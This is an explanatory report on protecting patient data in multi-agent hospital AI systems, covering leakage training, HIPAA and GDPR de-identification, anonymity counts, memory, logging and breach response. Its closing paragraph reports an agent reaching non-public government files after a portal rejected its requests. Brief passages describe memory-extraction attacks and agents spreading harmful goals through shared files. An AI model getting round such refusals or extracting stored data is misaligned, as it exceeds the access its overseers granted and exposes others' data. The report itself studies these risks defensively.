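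Both results can be right. Someone who looks for the pieces can combine messages if those pieces exist, but agents that leak by accident mostly state the fact outright. Ogundoyin and Ikram also counted only cases where the value itself was recovered. A company whose estimate rose from 1% to 15% would have recovered nothing by that standard, although it would have learned something about the man.

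### Training agents to give less away

Another approach is to train the models that write the messages. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied pipelines of two to five agents. During training, they penalised each agent according to an estimate of *I(Oᵢ;Sᵢ)*, the information its output carried about its own private data. A setting controlled the weight of this penalty relative to getting the task right.

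On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the penalty cut average estimated leakage in a two-agent LLaMA-7B pipeline from 0.49 to 0.06. An attacker failed to infer the private data in 81% of attempts, up from 42%, while success on ordinary questions fell from 95% to 89%. With five agents, the attacker's failure rate rose from 21% to 70%, and success on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 81%.

Asif and Amiri also prove a limit on how leakage builds up. If each of *N* agents leaks at most *ε* about its own data, the final output leaks at most *(2ᴺ − 1)ε* about all the agents' data combined, which for four agents is 15 times the individual limit. The proof assumes that the agents' secrets are independent of one another, so it doesn't cover the man's agents, which all work from one chart. The experiments don't test the combined limit, because they report the average leakage of individual agents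 instead of the total in the final output.

The medical label on these results is also a little misleading, because the private data in the MedQA tests were things like encoded prompts and internal routing information, not patients' diagnoses or drugs. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The attacker in the theory sees only the final output, while the man's main risk comes from an intermediate message. Because the penalty applies to each agent separately, outputs that pass individually could still reveal a secret when combined.

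*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) tests that last problem more directly, in online shopping. Its method, TWAIN, trains an agent to behave so that an observer can't tell apart two versions of a case that differ only in the customer's private details. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is certainty, an observer of one session scored 82.9 against an untrained agent and 4.5 against a trained one. Clues still added up slowly over repeated sessions, and the score against the trained agent rose to 9.4 after eight.

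A hospital can't retrain a model that it rents from an outside company. It could train the medication agent, which runs on the hospital's own servers and writes the messages that matter most here. But training that agent to hide the methadone is dangerous, because it might also leave the methadone out of messages to the physician, who has to be told.

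## Consulting an outside model without identifying the patient

The man's treatment agent sends its questions to an outside company because the hospital's own model is weaker at planning treatment. A hospital in this position has four options, each with some advantage.

| Option | What the company receives | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the full record under contract | His name, chart and methadone record | The model has every fact that might matter, and nobody has to predict which ones do | The company holds everything, and the hospital must justify sending a whole record |
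| Remove identifiers | The same chart without his name, address, dates and record numbers | Cheap software does it, and the clinical detail survives | The remaining detail may identify him, and the methadone is still there |
| Rewrite the question | "Adult, pneumonia without complications, no allergies, normal kidneys: which antibiotics?" | The hospital gets advice while sending very little | The rewriting model may drop a fact that matters, or invent one |
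| Keep everything local | Nothing | Nothing leaves, so there is no company to trust | The advice may be worse, and the hospital must buy, secure and update the hardware |

Removing identifiers sometimes takes patient data outside privacy law, though less reliably than many people assume, and a live question to a model is a difficult case.

### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA doesn't restrict health information that a hospital has properly de-identified, so the hospital could send it without a business associate contract. In its guidance, HHS explains the two ways to de-identify information.

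Under **safe harbor**, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to his relatives, employers or household. They include names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, every part of a date except the year, any place smaller than a state, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if they cover more than 20,000 people. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient. The same rules apply to free text.

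"A 46-year-old man with pneumonia who takes 90 mg of methadone a day" contains none of the identifiers on the safe harbor list. Removing those identifiers hides who the patient is but can leave his most sensitive information, here his methadone use, in the text.

A prompt sent during a patient's care poses another problem that a research data set doesn't. The company knows which hospital's account sent the prompt and when it arrived, so it has a location smaller than a state and a date very close to the admission date. HHS wrote the guidance with data sets in mind, long before hospitals consulted language models, so a hospital shouldn't assume that such a prompt qualifies as de-identified.

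The hospital may label the case "17" if it doesn't derive the number from information about the man and doesn't share the key. The RECONS filter derives its encrypted record numbers from the real ones, so they would not meet safe harbor.

Under **expert determination**, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document why. The expert considers whether the expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other information reasonably available to it. HHS does not require the expert to have a particular academic degree, and it sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

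Expert review suits a team of agents better because an expert can assess a method of producing data as well as a finished data set. A hospital could ask the expert to assess the fixed form that its treatment agent receives, including what the company running the outside model learns from the hospital's account and the time of each message. The expert would also have to consider whether the company could combine information from successive messages.

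HHS says that knowing about re-identification studies doesn't by itself give a hospital "actual knowledge". But if the hospital checks its own messages and concludes that the recipient could identify a patient, it has actual knowledge and can no longer rely on safe harbor for those messages.

### Pseudonymous or anonymous in Europe

Under the GDPR, patient data are pseudonymous when the hospital has replaced the identifiers but somebody can restore them with information kept separately, such as the hospital's key. The data are anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't apply to them, when nobody can identify the patient by any means reasonably likely to be used.

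The same message can be personal data for one holder but not for another. The leading case concerns the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks. It collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the Board still had to tell people where their comments might go, because it could identify them when it collected the comments.

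The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. A coded question about the man is therefore still personal data for a Spanish hospital, and the hospital's privacy notice should mention the model company. The company might be able to argue that it holds no personal data, but a lasting case number would weaken that argument, as one did for IQVIA.

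The EDPB followed the ruling in draft guidelines on anonymisation of 7 July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes their approach as "relative", meaning that anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. The law firm William Fry lists two of the criteria. Nobody should be able to link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another data set, or to draw an inference that is both specific and meaningful. Data that fail a criterion need further analysis before anyone can decide whether they are anonymous. The warnings about the QT interval and painkillers would probably fail the second criterion, since together they made it likely that the man is in opioid treatment.

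These guidelines are not final, and the legislation may change too. The consultation on the guidelines ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026). In September, governments were discussing a text under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, as Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. The position member states agreed in October keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

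### Counting the people who match

The main legal test in both the US and Europe is whether the recipient could work out who the patient is. One way to measure this is to count the people who fit the description. A quasi-identifier is a fact, such as age, sex or complaint, that doesn't identify anyone alone but may do so in combination with others. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, while the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%.

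Let *R* be a reference population, such as everyone in a hospital's emergency records, and let *Q* be all the messages sent about one visit. Then *k(Q)* is the number of people in *R* who match every quasi-identifier in *Q*. If *M₁* is the group that matches the first visit and *M₂* the group that matches the second, the linked count is the size of their overlap:

*k(linked) = |M₁ ∩ M₂|*

The overlap can't be larger than either group, and it is often much smaller. The example below starts with 205,504 emergency patients, the number in a real set of records, but the percentages are invented.

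| Fact in the messages | Share who match | Left, if the message gives his exact age | Left, if it gives an age range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 205,504 | 205,504 |
| Male | 48% | 98,642 | 98,642 |
| Aged 46, or aged 40 to 59 | 1.5%, or 28% | 1,480 | 27,620 |
| Came with fever and cough | 4% | 59 | 1,105 |
| Admitted | 35% | 21 | 387 |
| Came another time with a twisted ankle and went home | 3% of the others | 1 or 2 | About 13 |

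With his exact age, the first visit matches 21 people, and adding the twisted ankle leaves hardly anyone but him. Giving an age range instead makes the first visit look very safe, but linking the visits still narrows the matches to about 13 people. These estimates multiply the shares of people who match each fact, which assumes that the facts are unrelated, and they rarely are. A hospital can avoid this assumption by counting the matches in its own records.

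A large *k* protects less than it seems to if the matching patients all share the same sensitive information. If all 21 men took methadone, the company would know that the patient did, even without knowing which of them he was.

The company can intersect the two groups only if it knows that both visits belong to one person. It can learn this from a lasting case number or a shared conversation history. To prevent this, the hospital can use a new random code and a fresh session for each question, and have its own coordinator supply any context again. This works better when the questions are months apart than when they come on the same night. If the same hospital sends two questions ten minutes apart, both about an adult with pneumonia and normal kidneys, the company can easily link them without any code.

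### Rewriting the question

Most research on rewriting builds on *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), which puts a trusted local model between the user and a stronger remote one. The local model writes a new prompt without the private details, the remote model answers it, and the local model combines that answer with the original question. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, the system maintained response quality for 85.5% of questions and leaked 7.5% of the private details. The questions came from real chats about topics such as job applications, company finances and emails, and each was a single exchange.

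A rewriter has to judge which details the task needs. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) trained a small model to do this. They labelled the details in each question as either necessary or sensitive but unnecessary. They rewarded the model for keeping the necessary details and gave it the lowest score if any unnecessary ones remained. Their medical test used exam-style questions with irrelevant personal details added, and it compared all four of the hospital's options.

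| What happened to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged to GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o after Presidio, a redaction tool, removed identifiers | 64.2% |
| Rewritten and sent to GPT-4o, with a local model giving the final answer | 41.2% to 66.7% |
| Answered by the local model alone | 34.0% to 60.7% |

The ranges cover three small local models. Rewriting recovered between about a sixth and just under half of the accuracy that a hospital would lose by using only a local model. Some of the remaining loss comes from the local model, which still had to turn the advice into an answer. Redaction lowered accuracy by 15 points even though Presidio kept 95% of the necessary details, which suggests that a few missing words can make a clinical question hard to answer correctly.

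Only 4.2% of the medical rewrites contained an unnecessary detail that the researchers had labelled, against 47% to 63% for PAPILLON. However, a broader check using GPT-4o-mini, which covered any kind of leak, including clues that identify someone in combination, flagged 68.4% of the trained model's rewrites. Combined clues were the most common problem, at 39.6%. The rewriter also added a sensitive detail that wasn't in the original in 6.6% of cases. In one case, it added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child who turned pale while running. That addition is harmless, but an invented allergy would be harmful.

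*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) tries to address combined clues by adding *k* to PAPILLON. There was no register of real people to count, so GPT-5-mini estimated a population and the share of it with each trait, and the software multiplied these to get *k*. The researchers then used 166 everyday questions to tune the prompts of six local models, aiming to raise both answer quality and *k*.

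Tuning raised quality for five of the six models, but the estimated *k* barely moved. Leaks of explicit identifiers, which the tuning did not target, fell from 29% to 11% with Llama-3.2-3B but rose with four of the other models, in the worst case from 35% to 67%. The estimates of *k* are not based on real population figures. When GPT-5-mini lacks the information to estimate a population, the software assumes 400 million people, so a description that it can't interpret may count as almost perfectly anonymous, whereas a hospital would want the software to err toward underestimating anonymity.

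### PrivMeSA: learning what to withhold

The test closest to the man's situation counts matches in real hospital records. In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-IV-ED, a de-identified set of 425,087 emergency visits by 205,504 patients at one Boston hospital. They trained a local agent on 1,700 patients and reported their main results on 100 others, each with 3 to 10 visits.

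The agent replays a visit as it happened. It reads vital signs, orders tests and waits for the recorded results. It then predicts the main diagnosis, whether the patient went home and, for those admitted, whether the hospital would record a procedure. Before it answers, it can consult three remote specialists, all run on GPT-5.6-Luna. One interprets test results, one advises on diagnosis and coding, and one on whether to admit the patient. They can't open the chart, but each may ask for one more fact before giving advice.

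The researchers gave every patient an invented name, job, employer, address and next of kin, and told two of the specialists to ask about such details. The diagnostician asks about the patient's work and employer, and the clinician asks where the patient lives, who is at home and how they pay for care.

During training, the agent attempted each case eight times and learned from the attempts that scored above the group's average. Leaving out some detail, the score for one attempt was:

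*R = accuracy + 0.5 × discretion + 0.4 × anonymity*

Accuracy is the share of predictions that were right, and discretion is the share of the invented details that the agent withheld. To measure anonymity, an attacker model reads every message sent during the visit, including replies to the specialists' questions, and extracts the quasi-identifiers. Software then counts the patients in the registry who match, a number called *k*. Anonymity rises with the logarithm of *k*, so going from 10 matching patients to 100 raises the score as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Half of the anonymity score is based on all the messages together, and half on what the specialist who learned the most could see.

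The agent also keeps general lessons from earlier consultations and checks them before it sends anything out. In a separate run that began with an empty memory, this cut the number of messages by 15% without lowering accuracy. The next section covers the separate rules that stored lessons need.

PrivMeSA was compared mainly with two other methods. In plain delegation, the same local model, without training, consulted the same specialists under written rules to leave out registration details and give age ranges. In the PAPILLON version, a local model rewrote every message to a single remote consultant. A patient counted as re-identifiable if ten or fewer people in the registry matched, a threshold taken from US Medicare's rule against publishing very small counts. The local model in this table is Gemma 4 12B.

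| System | Accuracy | Cases in which a personal detail left | Visits with *k* of 10 or less | Patients with *k* of 10 or less after linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delegation | 0.564 | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| PAPILLON | 0.526 | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| PrivMeSA | 0.592 | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Local model alone | 0.485 | None | None | None |
| Local model alone, trained | 0.562 | None | None | None |
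| Remote model with the full record | 0.623 | Everything | Not counted | Not counted |

For one visit by an 81-year-old woman with breathlessness, Delegation's description was so detailed that only two patients in the registry matched it. PAPILLON hid her exact age but told the remote model that she had not had an invasive procedure, which the local agent had been unable to confirm. PrivMeSA described her as an older adult and declined to give her occupational history, and 22,799 patients matched that description.

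With a smaller local model, Granite 4.2 8B, PAPILLON sent personal details in 79.9% of cases and left 91% of patients re-identifiable after linking. PrivMeSA's figures hardly changed, at 0.2% and 0%.

Training produced nearly all of this protection. Without it, the same system sent a personal detail in 90.3% of cases, even though it was instructed not to. A version trained with specialists who never asked personal questions sent a personal detail in 80.8% of cases once the specialists began asking such questions. An agent can therefore seem to protect privacy until someone asks it a kind of question that its training didn't include.

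In a shorter experiment, removing the two privacy terms from the score barely changed accuracy during training (0.499 without them, 0.502 with them), but the median *k* fell from 1,954 to 20. Without those terms, the agent sent identifying facts that did not improve its predictions.

### How far to trust the result

PrivMeSA is more accurate partly because it was trained on recorded answers from the same hospital, while delegation and PAPILLON weren't. The fairer comparison is with the trained local model used without specialists, which scored 0.562, so the specialists added three points. They improved diagnosis (0.380 against 0.305) and procedure prediction, but the local model alone was slightly better at predicting which patients would go home. Training PrivMeSA took two days on two high-end graphics processors, which many hospitals could rent. For some tasks, training a local model may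 help more than consulting a better one.

Accuracy is low throughout. Even the remote model with the full record named the right category of diagnosis only 43% of the time. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 7%, so the systems had learned something. However, they were predicting what the hospital had recorded, and none of the tasks involved choosing a drug or detecting a drug interaction.

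The leak rates for delegation and PAPILLON are probably higher than a hospital would see in ordinary use, because the researchers told the specialists to probe. But the invented details were easy to withhold, because a next of kin's name seldom changes a diagnosis and the instructions listed such items as forbidden.

Discretion covers only registration details, so the facts that matter most to the man got no protection. The attacker collects demographics, means of arrival, number of earlier visits, vital signs and the complaint, but no medicines. An agent trained this way could write "takes methadone from an opioid treatment programme" in every message without losing a point. A hospital that copied the method would have to add its own list of sensitive diagnoses and drugs to the score.

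The attacker is weak in other ways. The researchers instruct it to ignore age ranges and anything the messages only imply, so "older adult" didn't reduce the woman's 22,799 matches. If the attacker misreads a vital sign and the patient no longer matches their own record, they leave that visit out. These choices make *k* look larger than it is. But PrivMeSA's median *k* after linking was 3,588, and even a tenth of that would be more than 350 people. The effect of a stronger attacker on the least protected patients is unknown.

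The test overstates the risk by assuming that the company has the hospital's whole patient register and knows which visits belong together. It also understates the risk by leaving out the date of the visit. In PrivMeSA, the median visit matched 7,916 patients, or 3.9% of the registry. If 200 people came to the emergency department on the night of the prompt and the same share matched, about eight would fit, which is below the study's own threshold. Someone would need both the prompts and a list of that night's patients to narrow the match this way. The company is unlikely to have that list, but an intruder in the hospital's systems or a curious employee might.

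### Choosing for the man with pneumonia

A rewritten question in a fixed form is the best of the four options because the patient's treatment agent is sending a common question with a short list of relevant facts. The hospital should keep its contract with the company even if it believes the form identifies nobody, because the account and the time of the prompt might still identify the patient.

If the patient had a rarer illness, such as an unusual infection after a transplant, the details a specialist needed would also be the ones that identified him. Rewriting the question would either remove those details or leave him identifiable. The physician might then do better to treat the record as identifiable and send a fuller version under contract, or to phone a human specialist.

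The hospital can also use PrivMeSA's count without its training. Before a form leaves the hospital, an ordinary program can count how many of the hospital's own patients match the fields in that form and in earlier forms about the same person, and hold the form back if the count is below a set number. The program should count recent patients separately because the date reveals so much. It would run entirely on the hospital's computers and use records the hospital already has.

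## Managing memory, logs and breaches

By the time the physician signs the new antibiotic plan, parts of the man's record are also in the agents' prompts and shared memory, and the logs may contain all of it. Each store needs its own rules, because an agent may need a finding for only a few minutes, while an auditor may need proof of access years later.

| Store | What to keep | For how long | Who may read it | Deleting one patient's data |
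|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working context: the text in one agent's prompt | The fields that agent may read, and its steps so far | Until the agent finishes its task | That agent | End the session and have any outside model company delete its copy |
| Case memory: notes the agents share about one patient | Findings in set fields, each with its source and case number | Until the physician signs the plan | Agents on the case, field by field | Delete everything under the case number |
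| Lasting memory: what agents carry from one patient to the next | General lessons that a clinician has approved | Until a review date, such as six months later | Agents that do the same job | There should be nothing to delete; if there is, remove the lesson and anything built from it |
| Logs: the record of what agents did | Who read or sent what, without the content | A fixed period, set in advance | Privacy and security staff, but no agent | Normally let the entry expire |

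These periods are suggestions. The EU's AI Act will set a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but otherwise the hospital mostly has to choose its own periods and record its reasons.

If the man comes back, the agents can read his chart again, which will have his current methadone dose instead of an old one, so they don't need to keep the case memory. Anything a clinician will need later, such as the reason for choosing doxycycline, belongs in the signed note.

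### How one patient's facts reach another's case

Some agents save finished cases as worked examples. When a new question arrives, software finds the most similar cases and adds them to the prompt, and the model adapts their answers.

Suppose the medication agent saves the man's whole case. A week later, a woman who also takes methadone arrives with pneumonia. The search returns his case because it resembles hers, which puts his age, dose and treatment programme in the prompt for her care. The agent might repeat these details to her physician. It might also mistake his 90 mg dose for hers, which could harm her.

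In 2025, researchers showed that someone who could only send an agent ordinary requests could word them to make it repeat private interactions from its memory. Researchers later found that information can also pass between users without an attack.

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about hospital databases and shares its stored work among all users. In one example, a user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. When another user later asks how many patients came last year, the agent applies that meaning without saying so and gives the wrong number. Across two clinical databases and a workplace chat system, conventions like this changed 57% to 71% of later results.

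The researchers picked conventions and questions that were likely to clash, so the problem should be rarer in ordinary use. They also measured wrong answers, not disclosures, and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Still, a memory that carries one user's rounding rule into another user's answer could do the same with a patient's dose.

Having a model clean each entry before saving it cut the rate from 57% to 6% in the chat system, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the clinical databases. The cleaner removed the convention from each entry's text but left it in the saved program code, which the agent then reused. A hospital that strips names from old cases could similarly leave the man's dose in a saved calculation.

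PrivMeSA, the system that learned what to withhold from outside specialists, stores general lessons instead of cases. Such lessons need rules of their own:

- A lesson contains no patient's values, dates or words, and no code from a case.
- It draws on several patients, because a lesson from one unusual case can identify that patient.
- A clinician approves it before any agent uses it.
- The hospital keeps a separate list of the cases behind it, so that it can find the lesson if it has to remove one patient's data.

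"Check for other QT-lengthening drugs before recommending azithromycin" would pass. This advice is in any good drug reference, so this team may not need a lasting memory.

Agents that share a workspace may still pass information on through it when their memory feature is off. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents with harmful goals used shared files to pass those goals on when their memory was off. The hospital should clear the workspace when it closes the case.

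### Keeping patients apart

The survey also describes disclosures between users caused by pooled retrieval, in which one search covers everyone's entries. The remedy is to restrict each search to one patient's entries before it runs. Telling the model to ignore other patients' entries is much weaker, because those entries are already in its context by then.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory requests, restricts each search to entries stored under one agent's identifier and logs the search. According to its documentation, anyone with the right identifier can extract everything that agent has stored. In a hospital, this could expose many patients' data, because the same medication agent handles every patient. The coordinator should therefore set the patient and case for each search, as it does for the EHR tools.

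The restriction has to cover every route to the data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a memory service that correctly identified each agent but ignored that identity when the agent requested an entry by number. An agent could therefore fetch an entry that belonged to another group of agents in the same organisation. The developers fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts then failed.

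Keeping patients' data separate doesn't stop an agent from combining one patient's entries from several visits. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this risk.

### Deleting every copy

The most direct evidence on deletion comes from consumer products. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave details of two invented people to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, deleted all the memory and chat history, and then asked about those details. All five still revealed some of them, at average rates from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. The researchers could see only the products' answers, so they couldn't tell where the surviving data was. A hospital's contracted service may work differently, but the hospital should test deletion before relying on it.

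The memory shown to users was also incomplete. Before deletion, asking specific questions recovered, on average, about 21 percentage points more of the invented details than the products displayed. So a hospital can't rely on a vendor's memory screen to find everything the product holds about a patient.

Cues such as "remember" in ordinary text can also cause a product to store more. When the researchers pasted in passages containing such cues, Copilot stored 25 percentage points more of the details and Claude 16 points more. Clinical notes often contain these phrases ("remember to repeat the ECG"), so a hospital should use software to control what enters memory rather than let the model react to the wording.

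Deleting the man's entry may leave his data in the search index, exported files and backups. The data may also survive in another form, such as a scanned letter from the treatment programme. *MemLeak* (2026) tests whether an agent told to forget a fact can recover it from an image it kept. Some software only hides what users delete. memorywire's searches skip entries with a deletion date, which suggests that the entries remain in the database.

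The hospital should keep a list of every place that holds copies, delete by case number in all of them, and repeat recent deletions whenever it restores a backup. According to Jarin and colleagues, reliably removing information from a trained model is an open problem, which is another reason to forbid vendors from training on prompts.

### Logging access without copying the record

An auditor needs to know which agent read what, for which task and on whose authority. The simplest way to record this is to save every prompt, reply and reasoning step, as debugging tools often do. But the log then becomes a second patient record without the chart's access controls, and engineers may be able to search it for sensitive terms such as "methadone".

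The log can record the event instead. This is an invented entry for the medication agent's reading of the man's drug list:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 December 2026, 14:02:07 |
| Case | 17 |
| Agent | Medication agent, version 3.2, using its own credentials |
| Task and purpose | Check proposed antibiotics; treatment |
| Authority | Physician 4471, who opened the case at 13:40 |
| Data read | Six medication orders, by reference number and version |
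| Decision | Allowed under access policy 9 |
| Result | Sent a "revise plan" form to the treatment agent (outside model) |
| Message code | 7F3A…C1 |

Only someone with permission to open the chart can follow the reference numbers to the exact versions that the agent read. The entry doesn't name the drug or the treatment programme, and it shouldn't include a revealing label such as "Part 2 record". The privacy office holds the key that links case 17 to him.

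Software calculates the message code from the message's text and a secret key. If a copy of the message turns up elsewhere, an auditor can use the code to check whether the copy matches what the agent sent. If the code were calculated from the text alone, an employee could work out what a message said by calculating codes for likely phrases ("methadone 90 mg") until one matched.

This kind of log works best when agents exchange fixed forms, because an auditor can reconstruct a form from its type and the entries behind it, but can't reconstruct a free-text message. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text in a separate encrypted store for perhaps 30 days and require two people to open it. Some leaks will be discovered after the text is deleted, and the hospital has to accept that or keep more sensitive data for longer.

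Logs are also less useful if agents use clinicians' accounts, which seems to be common. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders commissioned by Imprivata, which sells identity and access software. It found that 35% of their organisations run agents under a clinician's delegated identity, and another 46% mix delegated identities with separate service accounts. The log may then show that the physician opened the methadone record when she never looked at it. Each entry should name both the agent and the person it acted for.

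### What the law requires of these stores

HIPAA's Security Rule requires the hospital to have a way to record and examine system activity, review its logs regularly, document security incidents and their outcomes, and have a policy for disposing of electronic PHI (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, 2026). The hospital may give access only to people or "software programs" that have been granted access rights, so the rule clearly treats programs as possible users of PHI.

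The rule sets no retention period for activity logs, but the documentation it requires, such as policies and incident records, must be kept for six years (U.S. Government Publishing Office [GPO], 2020). Many hospitals also keep logs for six years, which is much easier to justify if the logs contain no clinical content. HIPAA gives patients no general right to have their data erased.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives patients a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. A patient usually can't have his chart erased, because the hospital has a legal duty to keep it. That duty is a weak reason to keep a leftover copy in an agent's memory. The hospital should delete such copies without waiting for a request, because the GDPR forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires. Keeping a log entry is easier to justify, since the hospital needs it to show who used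 the patient's data.

Under Article 15, he can also ask for a copy of his personal data, including anything in case memory, and the hospital normally has one month to reply. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that this right lets people learn when and why staff consulted their data, but normally not which employees did so. The hospital can answer such a request using a log that records each agent's task.

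### After a suspected leak

Suppose the booking agent finds the man's methadone entry in the case memory, which the hospital forgot to delete, and includes the entry in an email to the service that will bring his meals. The service calls the hospital to ask about it.

1. Contain it. The hospital suspends the booking agent's credentials and closes the old case memory, but leaves the medication agent running because other patients depend on it. It stops automatic deletion of the relevant logs and text, and asks the meal service directly to delete the email and confirm that it has done so.
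2. Reconstruct the flow. The log shows when the medication agent wrote the entry, when the booking agent read it and when the email left. The privacy office then checks who else received it and whether the same fault affected other patients.
3. Decide whether it is a reportable breach, and write down the reasons.
4. Notify the people and authorities who must know, and fix the fault before restoring the agent's access.

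eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2026) sets out the HIPAA test for a breach. Acquiring, using or disclosing PHI in a way the Privacy Rule forbids counts as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data were compromised. The hospital's risk assessment must cover at least four factors: what the data were and how easily someone could identify the patient from them, who received them, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The notification duty doesn't apply to data that were properly encrypted or destroyed.

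There are three exceptions:

- A staff member, or another person acting under the hospital's or business associate's authority, accesses PHI unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of that authority.
- Someone authorised to access PHI inadvertently discloses it to another authorised person at the same organisation, or within the same organised health care arrangement.
- The hospital believes in good faith that the unauthorised recipient could not reasonably have kept the information.

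The first two exceptions apply only if nobody later uses or discloses the information improperly. They also refer to people, not programs. A hospital could argue that an agent acts for the clerk or physician whose task it performs, but it would be safer to complete the four-factor assessment too.

| What happened | Under HIPAA | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The medication agent tells the hospital's own diagnosis agent more than it needs | Probably a permitted use, so no breach | Possibly excessive processing, but not necessarily a security breach |
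| The booking agent reads the methadone entry, and it goes no further | An internal exception may apply; otherwise, assess the risk | Probably a breach, but not reportable if it is unlikely to put the man at risk |
| The outside model company receives more than the hospital's protocol allows | The exception for colleagues doesn't fit, because the company is a separate organisation; its contract and proof of deletion lower the risk | Assess whether the disclosure was unauthorised and what risk remains |
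| The meal service receives the methadone entry | Presumed breach, and hard to rebut if someone has read the email | Report it, and probably tell the man |

The GDPR defines a breach as a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. An agent can therefore break the data minimisation rule without causing a notifiable breach. The hospital must record every breach, even one it doesn't have to report.

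| Who must hear | HIPAA deadline | GDPR deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, from a company that handles its data | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay |
| The patient | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay, if the risk to the patient is high |
| The regulator | With the patients' notices if 500 or more people are affected; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the calendar year | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk is unlikely |
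| The media | Within 60 days, if more than 500 residents of one state are affected | No general duty |

Under HIPAA, the time limit for reporting a breach starts when any staff member other than the person who committed it knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A leak that is obvious in a log may therefore count as discovered even if nobody reviews the log. If an outside company is legally the hospital's agent (meaning its representative, not software), the company's knowledge can also count as the hospital's. The contract should require the company to report breaches within a few days, because the hospital's own time limit could run out if the company takes its full 60 days.

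The hospital has the burden of proving that it gave every required notice or that no breach occurred. It must keep the evidence for six years under the documentation rule reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limit reports to high-risk breaches, but the current deadline applies until the law changes.

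### Incidents so far

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario wrote to a hospital about a privacy breach involving an AI tool that nobody there had approved (*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, 2025).

On 23 September 2024, the note-taking tool Otter.ai joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital and recorded them discussing seven patients. A physician who had left the hospital in June 2023 had installed the tool, and it found the meeting link in his personal calendar because the organiser had never removed him from the recurring invitation. The recording included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Staff discovered it when the tool emailed participants a summary and access to the transcript.

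The hospital asked all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't reply. The commissioner's office said that the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly, and recommended that it do so.

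The hospital notified the commissioner and the five surviving patients on 17 December, 85 days after the meeting. Ontario law doesn't use HIPAA's deadline, but a US hospital that discovered the recording on the day of the meeting would have had to notify patients by 22 November at the latest.

Afterwards, the hospital blocked AI note-takers on its own network. The block would probably not have stopped this one, because it joined through an outside account. In its letter, the commissioner's office recommended a virtual lobby where the host must admit each participant, and an audit of how the hospital removes departing staff's access. The letter did not impose a fine. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the commissioner published detailed guidance on AI scribes in early 2026.

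Unapproved tools appear to be common in US hospitals too, although the evidence comes from Imprivata, a vendor with a product to sell. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72% of leaders in Imprivata's survey said AI tools or agents were deployed without formal IT approval. Brinsa adds the qualifier "at least occasionally", so the figure doesn't mean that 72% of tools lack approval. The survey's published methods omit the response rate and how Imprivata recruited participants. The survey found that 28% of organisations already had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

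In Australia in June 2026, a more autonomous system, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending, reached non-public government files after a statistics portal repeatedly rejected its requests. Brinsa reports that officials believed the agent had taken no personal data, but their forensic review was unfinished when the prime minister disclosed the incident.

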